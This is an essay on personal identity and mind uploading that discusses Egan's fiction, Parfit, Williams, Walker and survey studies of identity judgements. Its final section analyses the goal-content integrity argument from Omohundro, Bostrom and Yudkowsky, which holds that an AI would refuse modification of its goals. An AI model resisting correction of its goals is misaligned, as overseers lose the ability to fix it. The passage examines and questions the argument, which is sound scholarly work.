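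In *Learning to Be Me*, by the Australian novelist Greg Egan (1995), a character uses the gradual argument on his wife. Nearly everyone in the story has a small computer in the skull, called the jewel. The jewel receives the same sensory input as the brain, and a second device, the teacher, compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and alters the jewel whenever they differ. Most people "switch" in their early thirties. Surgeons hand control of the body to the jewel, compare its signals with the brain's for a week, and then scrape the brain out.

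Daphne is afraid that the switch will kill her. Her husband, the narrator, asks whether she would still be herself if a machine replaced a small part of her brain destroyed by a stroke. She says of course she would. He asks whether that would still be true if it happened ten times, or a thousand, and at what "magic percentage" she would stop being Daphne. She calls this a cliché and bursts into tears.

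She could have given a better answer, which is that her brain won't be replaced bit by bit. Her jewel is already complete, and her brain will be whole until the surgeons discard it, so she will never be half one and half the other. Her husband could therefore be entirely right about strokes and she could still die in the operation. His argument also needs Chalmers's extra step from gradual to instant replacement, which Chalmers himself regards as open to doubt.

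Chalmers's argument about consciousness doesn't clearly cover the jewel either, because it applies to a system with the same causal organisation as the brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) similarly distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces a system's internal dynamics, from a simulation, which only has to match its outputs. Egan's teacher samples certain critical neurons and corrects the jewel until its thoughts agree with them. An engineering lecturer in the story says that a network trained this way can mimic almost any system without showing how that system works. The jewel may be an emulation, but its training doesn't guarantee that it is one.

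On the day of the operation, the narrator runs away and Daphne goes through with it. She writes to him that she is exactly the person she has always been and signs the letter "Your loving robot wife". The letter is no evidence that she survived, because the jewel spent decades learning to write whatever Daphne would have written. Chalmers predicts that once people have seen gradual uploading done, nearly everyone will come to regard it as survival. He is probably right about what people would believe. The narrator eventually books his own operation, partly because hundreds of thousands of people switch every day and the world goes on as usual.

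### One person and two copies

A brain that technicians replace part by part leaves one candidate for being Dave. Scanning can leave several. Schneider's objection to Theodore's upload relied on this, and so does the case of BioDave and DigiDave. The argument is more troublesome when neither candidate has the original body:

1. A machine that can make one copy of Dave can make two, each related to him exactly as a single copy would have been.
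2. The two copies are different people, since one can have a headache while the other doesn't.
3. One person can't be two people, so they are not both Dave. Neither has a better claim than the other, so neither of them is.
4. Whether a copy is Dave depends on its relation to Dave and not on whether another copy exists.
5. Therefore, a single copy isn't Dave either.

A closest-continuer theorist denies the fourth premise. On that view, a lone copy is Dave, but it stops being him if a technician in another building starts a second copy that continues Dave just as closely. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on something so remote. The argument can also apply to gradual replacement. Moravec's surgeon throws the brain tissue away, but if an assistant kept it alive and put it back together, there would be two claimants to the patient's identity.

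Parfit accepts that a copy isn't the original but denies that this matters very much. In *A Response*, written for a discussion with the philosopher Grant Gillett, he returns to his teletransporter case. A Scanner destroys the traveller's brain and body while recording the state of every cell. A signal carries the record to Mars, where a Replicator builds an exact copy out of new matter. Readers disagree about whether this is a way of travelling or a way of dying. Later, a new Scanner records the traveller without destroying his brain and body. He talks to his Replica and learns that he himself is about to die. The Replica tells him not to worry, promising to bring up the children and finish the book.

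Most people would find this poor consolation. Parfit thinks they believe in a further fact about identity, beyond all the physical and psychological connections between a person now and a person later, and that this fact must be either wholly present or wholly absent. He denies that it exists. He imagines a range of operations that replace anything from 1% to 100% of someone's cells with exact duplicates. After the 1% operation the patient is clearly still there, and most people say that after the 100% operation he isn't. Parfit compares asking whether he is there after 50% with asking whether a club that stopped meeting, and started again years later with the same name and rules, is the same club, when there is nothing left to find out once we know who met and when.

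If that is right, the dying traveller should think his prospect is "about as good as ordinary survival", because his Replica has the memories, character and intentions he would want to continue. Parfit adds that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated, because the special link people fear losing never existed. He admits that he finds this very hard to believe, and that his old belief comes back when he forgets the arguments.

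The teletransporter doesn't prove any of this, and Parfit doesn't say that it does. He uses imaginary cases to find out what people believe about themselves, and needs other arguments to show that the beliefs are false. Even the beliefs people express about this case are divided. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that teletransportation is survival and 31% towards the view that it is death. Among those who favoured a psychological theory of identity the figures were 67% and 22%, and among those who favoured a biological theory, 12% and 70%. Perhaps the case led them to their theories, but many may have had a theory first and based their answer on it.

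Parfit's advice is hard for a Copy in a computer to follow. In the prologue of *Permutation City* (Egan 1994), set in June 2045, Paul Durham has had his brain and body scanned, and the resulting Copy wakes in a simulated bedroom. Four earlier Copies of Durham have shut themselves down within fifteen minutes by their own clocks. This one sees why his preparations failed. Before the scan, he had comforted himself by thinking that his future included a man who would walk out of the clinic with "absolutely nothing to fear". That was true, and a philosopher who thinks a person survives as both branches could have told him so, but it doesn't comfort the Copy, whose simulated brain runs seventeen times slower than a real one while the other man lives in his flat and sleeps with his girlfriend.

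The Copy tries to shut himself down and finds that Durham, the original, has disabled the option and left a note explaining how important it is "that you – that we – succeed". The Copy reflects that he could never have done this to anyone else. Durham managed it by regarding it as a kind of self-control, like a man who locks up his own cigarettes. If Parfit is right that identity isn't what matters, the fact that the Copy used to be Durham gives Durham no special right to imprison him.

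In Egan's fictional 2045, 15% of Copies made from very old or dying people decide not to go on, and so does every Copy of a young, healthy person whose body is still alive outside. The figures are invented, but they suggest that an upload's own opinion about whether he has survived might depend on whether the original person is still living his life, a possibility that the philosophical cases tend to miss.

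### Walker's type and token

The philosopher Mark Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, thinks that the branching argument depends on an ambiguity between types and tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of a single type. *Hamlet* is also a type, so two copies are two tokens of the same play, and a faithful copy preserves the play even if Shakespeare's manuscript burns. If persons are types, two uploads can be different tokens and both be Dave. The argument's claim that one person can't be two would then be true only of tokens. Wiley made much the same point with the example of a copied chess game.

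Walker accepts that uploading destroys the token, but argues that people may still have good reason to upload. He imagines that benevolent aliens foresee that a stroke tonight will destroy many of your memories and much of your intelligence. They can build a replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of you may live. He expects many people to choose the replica, just as they would choose a complete copy of a lost Shakespeare play over a manuscript missing its last two pages.

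Even if most people would choose to save the healthy replica, they might not think they would survive as the replica. A parent may be willing to die so that a child can live, without expecting to survive as the child. Similarly, a professor who wants his lectures given and his family looked after has reason to pick the healthy replica whether or not he would be that replica. To find out whether people think they would *be* the replica, one would have to ask a different question, such as which of the two they would rather have tortured tomorrow.

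Walker's other example, in which the aliens have secretly been replacing everyone's body each night, looks stronger. On learning this, few people would conclude that they were born this morning and had no children. But last night's replacements would remember having lived for years whether or not they had, so their confidence isn't evidence either way. The example does show how much we would have to give up to accept a bodily theory.

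It is also unclear what the type includes, because a person, unlike a play, keeps changing. If Dave's type is his exact pattern at the moment of the scan, neither copy belongs to it an hour later, and Dave himself wouldn't have either if he had stayed at home. A looser type, made up of his character and most of his memories, would include both copies at first, but it is less clear how long both would continue to belong to it. Ross Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, an essay on *Permutation City*, points out that a Copy begins to diverge from its original as soon as it becomes conscious, and quotes the novel's phrase "irreversibly different people".

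Walker and Parfit both apply their views to crime and reach different conclusions. In Walker's example, McCoy murders Hatfield and then has himself destroyed and replicated. If a person legally dies with his body, McCoy's replica is a new and innocent person, and people like McCoy, who expect to survive, can kill without being punished. Walker counts this as a reason to prefer the psychological theory. It is a reason to write the law carefully, but a legislature could hold replicas liable for debts and crimes without deciding who they are. Parfit imagines a judge who sentences his Replica for a crime that Parfit committed before the Replica existed. The Replica protests that he didn't choose to have Parfit's memories, and most of us would take his side. Parfit suggests that if only the further fact could make someone deserve punishment, and there is no such fact, then nobody ever deserves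 it.

Schneider says that an upload wouldn't be the person who went in. In *Should You Upload Your Mind?* (2023), Sebastian Gäb argues only that we have no reason to be sure it would be. He cares about whether he will still be having experiences after the operation, and he thinks the survival of his memories and character can't guarantee that. He can imagine having had a different body, past and personality, such as those of an eighteenth-century Polynesian fisherman, while still being the one who experienced it all. He calls this bare point of view the minimal self. If it is attached to Gäb's mind only by accident, copying that mind into a computer may leave it behind.

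Being able to imagine something doesn't make it possible, and it is unclear what Gäb is imagining when he subtracts his body, memories and character and says that *he* is still there. He admits he doesn't know how this minimal self lasts from one day to the next, but says he knows it does because his experiences go on being his. An upload would say the same on its first morning, with the same confidence. If this is enough to show that Gäb survives sleep, it should also be enough to show that a person survives uploading. If it isn't enough, Gäb may have been dying every night. He ends by advising a dying patient to accept uploading because such a patient has nothing to lose, but this reason doesn't apply to a healthy person.

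### "I woke up in the machine"

Novelists can settle, without argument, whether an upload is conscious and whether it is the same person who was scanned. Suppose a story contains the sentence "I lay down in the scanner, and I woke up in the machine." Waking implies that somebody in the machine is conscious, and using "I" for both the person who lay down and the one who woke implies that the person survived. A philosopher who wanted either conclusion would have to state it as a premise, which critics could attack. In the story, both are built into the narrator's use of "I", and readers have to accept them to follow the story.

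A story told in the third person can also assume that a character survives by keeping the same name, and a film can do so by keeping an actor's face or voice. Moravec's account of the robot surgeon calls the patient "you" both before and after the skull is emptied. Robin Attfield raised this complaint about Parfit in the discussion printed after Parfit's response. He said that, on a straightforward reading of the teletransporter's opening passage, the identity of the traveller with the Replica is "just assumed". (The passage that Walker quotes from it has a narrator who says "I am often Teletransported".) Gäb himself tells readers who doubt that he could have been in another body to watch the first season of *Altered Carbon*, a television series in which people move their stored minds between bodies. The scripts still call the hero Takeshi Kovacs after he changes bodies. Viewers follow this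 easily, but that shows only that they have learned how the series uses the name.

The sentence is hard to write neutrally. "It woke up in the machine, believing that it was Anna" implies that she has not survived, and Bernard Williams's paired cases suggest how much such differences in wording can matter. "Someone woke up who remembered being Anna" leaves her survival open but still assumes that there is someone. A reader can try all three versions and notice whether the feeling that Anna has survived changes with the wording, which would mean that the feeling came from the grammar.

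Egan built "Learning to Be Me" around this weakness. Personal Anthology's *‘Learning to Be Me’ by Greg Egan* dates the story to 1990 and describes it as being about narrators and viewpoints. The narrator says "I" from the first sentence, when he is six and has just heard about the jewel inside his skull. He grows up, argues with Daphne, runs away from the hospital, and at twenty-eight books another operation. Readers naturally assume that the brain is narrating. Two months before the operation, he is shopping for groceries on a screen and decides to order apples, but his hand moves on to the next item. He tries to stand up and can't. He watches his body order pineapples, catch a train and go for a swim.

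The narrator thinks at first that the jewel has taken control of his body. He then works out that this is impossible, because it would take surgery that nobody has performed. The brain still controls the body. The narrator is the jewel, and his thoughts have diverged from the brain's because the teacher has broken down.

The reader could not have known this earlier in the story, because the brain and the jewel had the same thoughts until the breakdown. Every "I" in the childhood scenes could refer to either of them. The reader was sure it meant the man only because "I" usually refers to a human.

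The jewel now has to avoid discovery, because if the surgeons notice the fault they will switch the teacher back on, and its corrections will erase him. After the operation he opens his eyes and finds that he can clench his fist. The reader knows that the man who signed the consent form is also awake in the same skull, unable to move or scream, and that in a week the surgeons will scrape him out. The doctor and the new girlfriend tell the narrator that his fears were groundless, as they would be in an ordinary uploading story, where waking in his new form would be the happy ending. He survives with a guarantee of something close to eternity, and the story's first-person grammar stays consistent from the first line to the last.

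If the brain had narrated the same events, they would have been a murder story that ended a week after the operation. Egan has the surviving jewel narrate the ending, and the jewel reverses the usual doubt. He says that the dead man doesn't seem quite real to him, and that he can't know whether the man's inner life was anything like his own.

This shows that somebody else may have died even if the survivor remembers everything and feels that he lived through it all. It doesn't show that everyone who switches in Egan's world dies. When the narrator was fourteen, he decided that as long as the jewel and the brain stayed in step there was only one person, with a spare, as people have a spare kidney. That may have been true of him until the teacher failed, and it may still be true of Daphne. The jewel can't decide whether the teacher has been murdering him every microsecond for twenty-eight years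 or whether he has existed for only seven weeks. Egan also had to assume that the jewel is conscious to make him the narrator, so a reader who thinks that only brains have experiences will conclude that the man died and a machine continued his account.

In *Permutation City*, Egan used a name for the same purpose. The prologue begins "Paul Durham opened his eyes", and the reader learns several paragraphs later that the room is a simulation. Egan then puts quotation marks around "no longer" and "again" when he writes that the Copy is no longer flesh and blood and will never inhabit his real body again, because somebody who has never had a body can't stop having one. From then on the narration mostly calls the Copy "Paul" and the man outside "Durham". When the Copy finds the note, he bellows "DURHAM!" at a person he had thought of as himself until that morning.

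The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) had already played a similar trick on an audience in *Where Am I?*, which he wrote as a talk about his own adventures. The Pentagon sends him to recover a nuclear warhead from under Tulsa. Its radiation harms only brains, so surgeons leave his in a vat in Houston and connect it to his body by radio. They assure him that this only stretches the nerves, and that moving his brain an inch would make no difference to his mind. This is the gradual argument again, applied to distance instead of neurons. Looking at the vat, he tries to think "Here I am, suspended in a bubbling fluid" and can't. When the radio links fail underground, he suddenly finds it natural to think of himself as a brain in Houston. He suspects that his sense of where he is, which has followed the signals, is a poor guide to where he really is.

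Later Dennett gets a new body and learns that the technicians have been running a computer duplicate of his brain, called Hubert, on the same inputs. A switch decides whether the brain or Hubert controls the body. He flips it back and forth, even in the middle of a sentence, and notices only the click. Moravec's patient holds a button that works the same way. Dennett asks for the switch's two positions to be left unmarked, so he no longer knows whether he is running on a brain or a computer, and he says this hardly troubles him. He thinks he would survive as long as either stayed connected to a body.

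Then he flips the switch in front of his audience, and a voice shouts "THANK GOD!" The brain and Hubert fell out of sync two weeks ago. Since then, one has controlled the body while the other has been trapped, feeling it do things he didn't intend. The new speaker doesn't know whether he is the brain or Hubert either. He promises to find his "brother" a body, offers to toss a coin for this one, and apologises to the audience because the talk wasn't exactly the one he would have given.

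Dennett's speaker is kinder than Egan's jewel and more open about the change. The audience knows that a different person is now saying "I" only because he tells them. If he had finished the lecture without telling them, they would have thought the same man gave the whole talk, and the printed text would not have shown the change either.

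## Whether judgements about imaginary identity cases can be trusted

*The Self and the Future* (Williams, 1970) describes one operation in two ways that seem to support opposite theories of who survives it.

In the first description, a machine swaps the information in the brains of two people, A and B, so that the person in each body has the other's memories and character. Before the operation, the experimenter says that he will afterwards give one of the two resulting people $100,000 and torture the other, and he asks A and B to choose selfishly who gets what. Suppose A wants the money to go to the person in B's body, but the experimenter tortures that person instead. The victim remembers being A and protests that he chose the opposite. It is natural to say that A has moved into B's body and had bad luck. Williams also tried the other combinations of choices, and a case in which A, an anxious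 man, expects to keep his own body and lose his anxiety to somebody else. Afterwards the person in B's body, who remembers being A, reports that he is still anxious. All these results suggest that people should identify themselves with their memories, not their bodies.

In the second description, somebody who has you in his power says he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this conversation, then that you will have forgotten everything else, and then that you will have false memories. Finally he says he will copy these from the brain of another living person, whose past they will match. Williams thought none of this would comfort you. People can go mad and still feel pain, and the prospect of madness would "merely compound the horror". But the torturer has described half of the first operation, in which A had good reason to choose torture for the person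 in his old body.

The second description differs in that the torturer keeps saying "you" and hardly mentions the other person. Williams didn't think this made it misleading. He defended the fear on the principle that your impressions of your past don't affect whether you will feel pain. Some other fears do depend on your state of mind. If you are terrified of heights but will lose the phobia tonight, you needn't dread standing on a mountain tomorrow, whereas torture will hurt whatever you remember. The principle is true of anyone who survives to be tortured, but someone who thinks identity depends on psychology will say that the person tortured after the operation won't be you.

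Williams also linked the two descriptions by a series of operations, set out in a Pomona College handout, *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023). In the first, A loses his memory. The next ones also change his character, give him fictitious memories, make these fit B, and then copy them from B's brain while leaving B as he was. In the last, B receives A's memories as well. A would presumably survive amnesia, and the last step changes nothing in A's own head, so it is hard to say at which step he could have left his body. One could answer that there is no sharp line, just as there is none between orange and red. According to the handout, Williams replied that a person's continued existence is all or nothing, and asked readers to consider what they would fear. Parfit drew the opposite conclusion from his own series of operations.

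Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, adds a third description. The torturer says that tomorrow you will wake in an unfamiliar body with all your memories, and that he will torture you there. This is frightening too. The operation is the same as before, but in this description you have left your old body. If you could either stay in your body or leave it when undergoing the same operation, then neither your body nor your psychology determines where you go. Ninan concludes that imagining the operation from the inside supports the "simple view", on which identity is a further fact beyond bodily and psychological continuity, though he doesn't claim that the view is true.

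### Old words and new cases

Perhaps the conflict arises because we are applying the phrase "same person" to cases that its ordinary use doesn't settle. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that words have any logical force "beyond what our past needs have invested them with". People have needed to know who owes a debt or whether the man at the door is the husband who went to war, but never which of two copies of a person owns a house. The word "mother" raised a similar problem when doctors became able to implant one woman's egg in another. Until then, the woman who supplied the egg had always been the woman who gave birth, so earlier usage gave no way to decide which of the two was the mother.

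Parfit accepted part of this objection. He wrote that if we imagine away the natural facts on which our concepts rely, it may be pointless to ask what we would then say. But he used his cases to study beliefs, not concepts, and he pointed out that people who imagine themselves in the teletransporter are convinced that they would either live or die, rather than merely baffled. This is a good reply to Quine, but it shows only that the cases are evidence about what people believe.

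The judgements might go wrong even if the concept is precise. According to *Gendler on Why We Can't Trust Thought Experiments on Personal Identity*, the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler argues that the conditions that define sameness of person are not the ones we use to recognise people. We might recognise someone by a face, a voice and a shared memory of last summer. This works because these features normally occur together, but the habit misleads us when an imaginary case separates them. Williams's descriptions fit this account quite well. In the first, a man remembers being A and complains as A would, while in the second, a body is threatened today and in pain tomorrow, so each may trigger a different habit. The summary argues that Gendler mishandles her central example. Her general argument could still be right, but it needs evidence about how people actually make these judgements.

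### Universities that double in size

Kathleen Wilkes's book *Real People* (1988) contains the best-known attack on imaginary identity cases. Philosophers often imagine people who split in two like amoebae. Wilkes asks how often these people split, whether they can predict or prevent it, and whether pregnant women can split. She also asks how marriage could work, and how a university could work if it doubled in size every few days (quoted in Beck 2016, *Reconsidering a transplant*).

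*Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (Muñoz-Corcuera, 2017) explains why Wilkes wanted philosophers to specify the background to their imaginary cases. An experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest constant. If a philosopher describes a person splitting in two but leaves the rest unspecified, each reader fills it in differently, as readers of novels do, and nobody can tell whether a verdict comes from the splitting or from what the reader added. Wilkes also wanted imaginary cases to respect current science. We can picture an iron bar floating on water, but iron is too dense to float. Similarly, she thought, we can picture a person splitting, but biology rules it out in the world we know, and we have no idea what we would want to say in a very different one. She advised philosophers to study real scientific cases instead.

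Her restriction counts more strongly against cases of spontaneous splitting than against cases of uploading. Nobody can copy a human brain, but no established theory says that copying its organisation is impossible in the way that floating iron is. Parfit drew the same distinction when he called an exact replica of a person merely technically impossible.

Beck's main reply is that Wilkes is "mistaking us for them". People in a world where everyone splits might well have a different concept of a person, and we can't work out what it would be. But we only have to say whether our present concept applies to the case, and readers of science fiction do this without difficulty. The case can also be much simpler than Wilkes's. To find out whether being the same person requires having the same body, we can imagine a single transplant in a hospital and leave the rest of society unchanged.

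He is right, which makes most of Wilkes's questions irrelevant. Muñoz-Corcuera objects that one of her worries remains, because an unstated change in the background might affect what *we* say now. If we deny that a patient has survived, we may be reacting to his loss of memory or to something we assumed about how his family would treat him.

Beck also thinks that an imaginary case can refute a theory but can hardly confirm one. A story in which a woman gets a new body is consistent with the psychological theory, but also with many others. But if we readily agree that she survives, a theory that says survival requires the same body has misdescribed our concept. This is more careful than the usual practice, but it doesn't solve Williams's puzzle. His first description counts against the bodily theory and his second against the psychological theory, so anyone who trusts both judgements must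 reject both theories.

Muñoz-Corcuera defends these judgements differently. He thinks that readers of an identity case build a mental model, rather than an argument, and see whether their concept of a person applies to it. Similarly, to decide whether four elephants would fit in a neighbour's living room, you would probably picture the room, take out the furniture and put the elephants in. The readers' judgement is more trustworthy the more the imagined situation resembles ours in the respects on which the concept depends. If we know only that a Martian has split like an amoeba, we can't say anything useful, because we don't know whether Martians have minds. A case can involve magic, though, if the method of swapping bodies makes no difference to who is who.

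Muñoz-Corcuera praises a story by the philosopher Marya Schechtman. A toxin destroys people's livers, and hospitals learn to clone replacements. It then attacks other organs, until doctors can save a patient only by moving the cerebrum, the largest part of the brain, into a cloned body. Everybody calls this a "full body transplant", and patients go back to their jobs and families. Muñoz-Corcuera finds the society so familiar that he applies his concept without hesitation and judges that the patients survive.

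But everyone in Schechtman's story takes it for granted that the patients survive, and a reader may simply be going along with them. Beck wrote a version in which society treats the old body, alive but without a cerebrum, as the original person. The recipient of the cerebrum keeps going to the hospital to plead for recognition and gets a restraining order. Beck expects us to find this monstrous, which would mean that our judgement doesn't just follow the custom in the story. Muñoz-Corcuera thinks the case is weak because it doesn't explain why anyone would perform the operation and then treat the recipient like that. Novels have room for such explanations. *Permutation City* answers many more of Wilkes's questions than a paragraph about amoebae could, but it also gives its author many more ways to influence the reader's judgement.

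### Three tests from the laboratory

Meier (2022), in *Can thought experiments solve problems of personal identity?*, tests imaginary cases against three standards for experiments, illustrated with bathroom scales. The scales are *objective* if only your weight and local gravity affect the reading. They are *reliable* if they give the same reading whenever you step on them, and *valid* if they measure your weight rather than, say, the room's temperature.

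He argues that the teletransporter fails the test of objectivity because it could change many things at once. The machine could store a traveller's record for a hundred years before building the replica. Parents could use this delay to meet their children when the children were older than them. People who lived with such machines might think about death very differently. Changing all this at once is like giving a patient two new drugs and trying to work out which one helped. The case also does badly on the reliability test, since philosophers who consider the same case disagree about who survives.

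The philosopher Peter Unger imagines surgeons dividing his brain until each neuron sits in its own dish, connected to the others by radio, and asks whether he would still exist. Meier thinks the answer depends on so many impossible technologies that it tells us little about our own survival. Meier doesn't raise this objection to trolley problems, because everyone knows how a railway switch works.

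Meier shows that hidden changes could affect our judgement of the teletransporter, but not that they do. Most people who wonder whether the traveller dies probably never think about parents being younger than their children. A test of whether such details matter would have to add or remove them and compare people's answers. Meier doubts that this would help much, since people fill in many details without noticing and couldn't report them all.

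He also answers Parfit. If there is a fact about whether we would survive a brain transplant, it depends on our bodies and brains, not on what we believe. And if the cases only reveal beliefs, the disagreement about them suggests that people often don't know what to believe. This last point depends on how much people disagree, which psychologists can measure.

### What people say when asked

Sergey Blok, George Newman and Lance Rips (2005) asked people about a brain transplant and varied whether the patient's psychology stayed intact. Participants judged that the patient survived only if the psychology did. A similar study by Rips and colleagues described surgeons putting the brain of a man named Jack into a robot. Participants tended to say that the robot was still Jack only if the brain had kept his memories.

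Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno (2010) repeated the transplant study with a scale from 0 to 9. The mean rating for survival was 5.95 when the operation preserved the patient's psychology and 4.09 when it didn't. The difference was statistically significant, but both means are within a point and a half of the midpoint, 4.5. A mean of 4.09 could come from many people who were unsure or from two groups who firmly disagreed.

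*How Many of Us are There?*, which Nichols wrote with Tierney, Howard and others, reports that over 70% of participants mentioned psychological features such as memory when asked what someone in the future would need in order to be the same person as them. Over 80% rejected the claim that a future person could be them without any of their memories. Other participants read a version of Williams's second description, in which surgery permanently removes your thoughts, memories and personality, and doctors then give you a series of painful injections. They overwhelmingly agreed that "you will feel the pain".

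Williams seemed to have predicted ordinary people's judgements correctly. Nichols and Bruno found the same pattern when both descriptions used the same grammatical person, so the difference in judgements wasn't due to one description being about "you" and the other about somebody else.

Tierney and colleagues think that people have two conceptions of the self, one made up of psychological traits and one closer to a living body. To test this, they had some participants read that a person's core identity changes greatly over time and others read that it stays stable. They then asked 182 people to imagine that they had cheated in an exam. Those who had read about great change thought they deserved less punishment than those who had read about stability if the cheating had happened a year ago, but not if it had happened a week ago. Another 132 people imagined having a root canal in a week or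 a year. They were more anxious about the earlier date, but what they had read about identity made no significant difference. People may therefore use the trait conception when they think about blame and the bodily one when they think about pain. Or they may have only one conception and expect a root canal to hurt however much their character changes.

*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* (Latham, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a fuller test. The researchers recruited 1,517 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded 784 who left questions unanswered or failed a comprehension check. The other 733 had each read one of eight versions of a story. In half of the versions, doctors moved a patient's brain and psychology into a new body, and in the other half they wiped the brain to prevent an infection. The procedure either succeeded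 or failed, and the patient either did or didn't get painful injections afterwards. According to the researchers, neither psychological nor bodily continuity remained when the procedure failed.

In all eight versions, a majority said that they would survive. Williams's pattern requires people to say that they would die when the relevant kind of continuity is lost, and most of them didn't. Failure did reduce the number who expected to survive, but only in some versions:

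| Procedure | Injections? | Question | Did failure reduce "yes" answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology moved to a new body | No | Do you survive? | Yes |
| Psychology moved to a new body | Yes | Will you feel the pain? | No |
| Brain wiped | No | Do you survive? | Yes |
| Brain wiped | Yes | Will you feel the pain? | No |

Latham and colleagues suggest that the presence of pain counteracts the effect of failure. But the versions with injections also used a different question, "Will you feel the pain?" instead of "Do you survive?" Unlike the second question, the first presupposes that there will be pain and prompts readers to imagine feeling it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the injections from the effect of the question.

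The second study recruited 2,311 people, kept 1,109 of them and tested three possible explanations for the earlier answers. One was that participants had assumed that some stream of consciousness continued through the operation. The researchers told some of the new participants that, after a failed procedure, no stream of consciousness connected the patient's earlier and later mental states. Most still said that they would survive or feel the pain, and their answers didn't differ significantly from those in the first study. Another possible explanation was that participants had trusted the doctors not to offer a treatment that would kill the patient. Replacing the doctors with scientists who didn't care whether anyone survived made no significant difference either.

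Or perhaps participants couldn't easily imagine that a new person had come into existence. The researchers gave the patient who wakes up a separate name and asked whether that patient would wake up or feel the pain, and then whether the participant *was* that patient. Fewer people expected pain after a failed brain wipe than in the original version, but the other comparisons with the first study showed no significant change. The second question is more revealing, because a "yes" to the first shows only that participants expected somebody to wake up or be in pain. Of 392 people, 62.5% said that they were the patient and 37.5% said that they were not.

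The researchers conclude that most people think survival requires very little. Some may believe in a featureless soul that can outlast both memory and body. Or people may have several concepts, including a minimal one for bare survival and another that matters for responsibility. Either way, they argue, the answers are consistent, so there is no special reason to attribute them to bias.

That conclusion is stronger than the results allow. The researchers excluded about half of each sample, defending this by noting that 33% and 44% of Nichols and Bruno's philosophy students had failed a single comprehension question. Every story also addressed the reader as "you", and describing what will happen to "you" after the operation gives the reader some reason to assume that "you" still exist. Nichols and Bruno's results suggest that switching to the third person makes no difference, but a name can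 imply the same thing, as Takeshi Kovacs's does. Readers who habitually followed the pronoun or the name would answer "yes" in all eight versions, which would make their answers look consistent.

In another experiment, judgements about identity depended on whether a person had changed for the better, which seems irrelevant to whether he had survived. Parfit had imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants and asks his wife to promise that she won't let his older self prevent it. LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity* describes a comparison of this case with a reversed version, in which the young man wants to keep the land and the old man wants to give it away. Participants agreed more strongly that the old man was the same person in the second version, in which he had improved.

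The participants may have meant something else by "the same person". *One—But Not the Same* points out that the phrase has more than one ordinary use. We can tell the story of a boy who becomes an elderly general and call him "he" throughout, whether or not we would say he is still the same person. A participant who says the old Russian isn't the same person may mean that his ideals have gone, without thinking that anybody has died. Surveys about uploading would have to distinguish these meanings.

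### Agreement and truth

Even if better experiments removed all these doubts, and everybody gave the same answer however the researchers worded the story, that answer could still be wrong. If Meier's scales always read one kilogram too low, they are reliable but not valid. We can discover this by putting a known weight on them, but we have no patient who is known to have survived replication against whom to check our judgements.

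By the rule about likelihood ratios, the judgement "I would survive" is evidence of survival only if people are more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Tierney and colleagues explain the judgement in a way that makes this doubtful. You can imagine sitting in a rocking chair at eighty without asking whether you will still have your present character, and you can imagine a future pain in the same way. If you imagine yourself in the scene without considering what connects you to the person there, you will expect to feel the pain whether or not you would survive, so the ratio is close to 1. According to Omoge (2023), in *Imagination, Thought Experiments, and Personal Identity*, Nichols himself thinks we might trust imaginary cases about the self only if they avoid the word "I".

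Asking more people wouldn't solve this problem. If 733 people agree because their imaginations work in the same way, their answers are not 733 independent pieces of evidence, just as twenty novels that copied an idea from one author don't count as twenty forecasts. If most people believed in a featureless soul, that belief would explain their answers without showing that such souls exist.

Agreement would be stronger evidence if the question were only about our concept of identity, as Beck intends. What competent speakers consistently say is good evidence of what their words mean, although on Gendler's account even they may misapply a word in unfamiliar cases. But a man about to enter Parfit's scanner wants to know whether he will have any more experiences. He could accept a survey's finding that his neighbours will call the replica by his name and still fear that his own experiences will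 end.

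## The murder pill and the argument that agents keep their goals

Unlike a man about to enter Parfit's scanner, who doesn't know whether he will exist tomorrow, someone about to take a pill that changes what they want will presumably survive. But they may then work against everything they care about today.

The usual example is a story about Gandhi, told in a few lines in Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and somebody offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. If he knows what the pill does, he refuses it, because he expects that he would commit murders after taking it, and he thinks that would be bad.

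Yudkowsky (2008) described a similar pill in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Some people had told him that a safe AI was impossible, because a powerful enough AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He replied that being able to change its goals wouldn't give the AI a motive to do so. As an example, he said he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

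The computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalized the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then act against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it.

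*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the tendency of agents to keep their goals "goal-content integrity" and limits it to terminal goals. Agents routinely drop subgoals when they learn something new. For example, a parent who wants a house for the children's comfort may settle for a flat near a park. Bostrom thinks that for software agents, keeping terminal goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy as long as one of them pursues the goal.

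The argument has four premises:

1. The agent predicts what it would do after the change.
2. It judges that future by the goals it has now.
3. By those goals, the change would make things worse.
4. It acts on that judgement.
5. Therefore, it refuses the change.

The Gandhi example makes the argument more persuasive than it should be, because readers share his view of murder. In *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, erratio (2010) compares him with Charlie, a depressed man who is certain that life is meaningless and terrible. Charlie would refuse a perfect cure because he doesn't want his future self to be under the delusion that everything is fine. His reasoning has the same form as Gandhi's, but many readers will hope that he takes the pill. The argument gives a reason to expect agents to keep their goals, but it doesn't show that those goals are worth keeping. Arbital also applies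 it to the paperclip maximiser, whose goal readers don't share.

### When a change of goal pays

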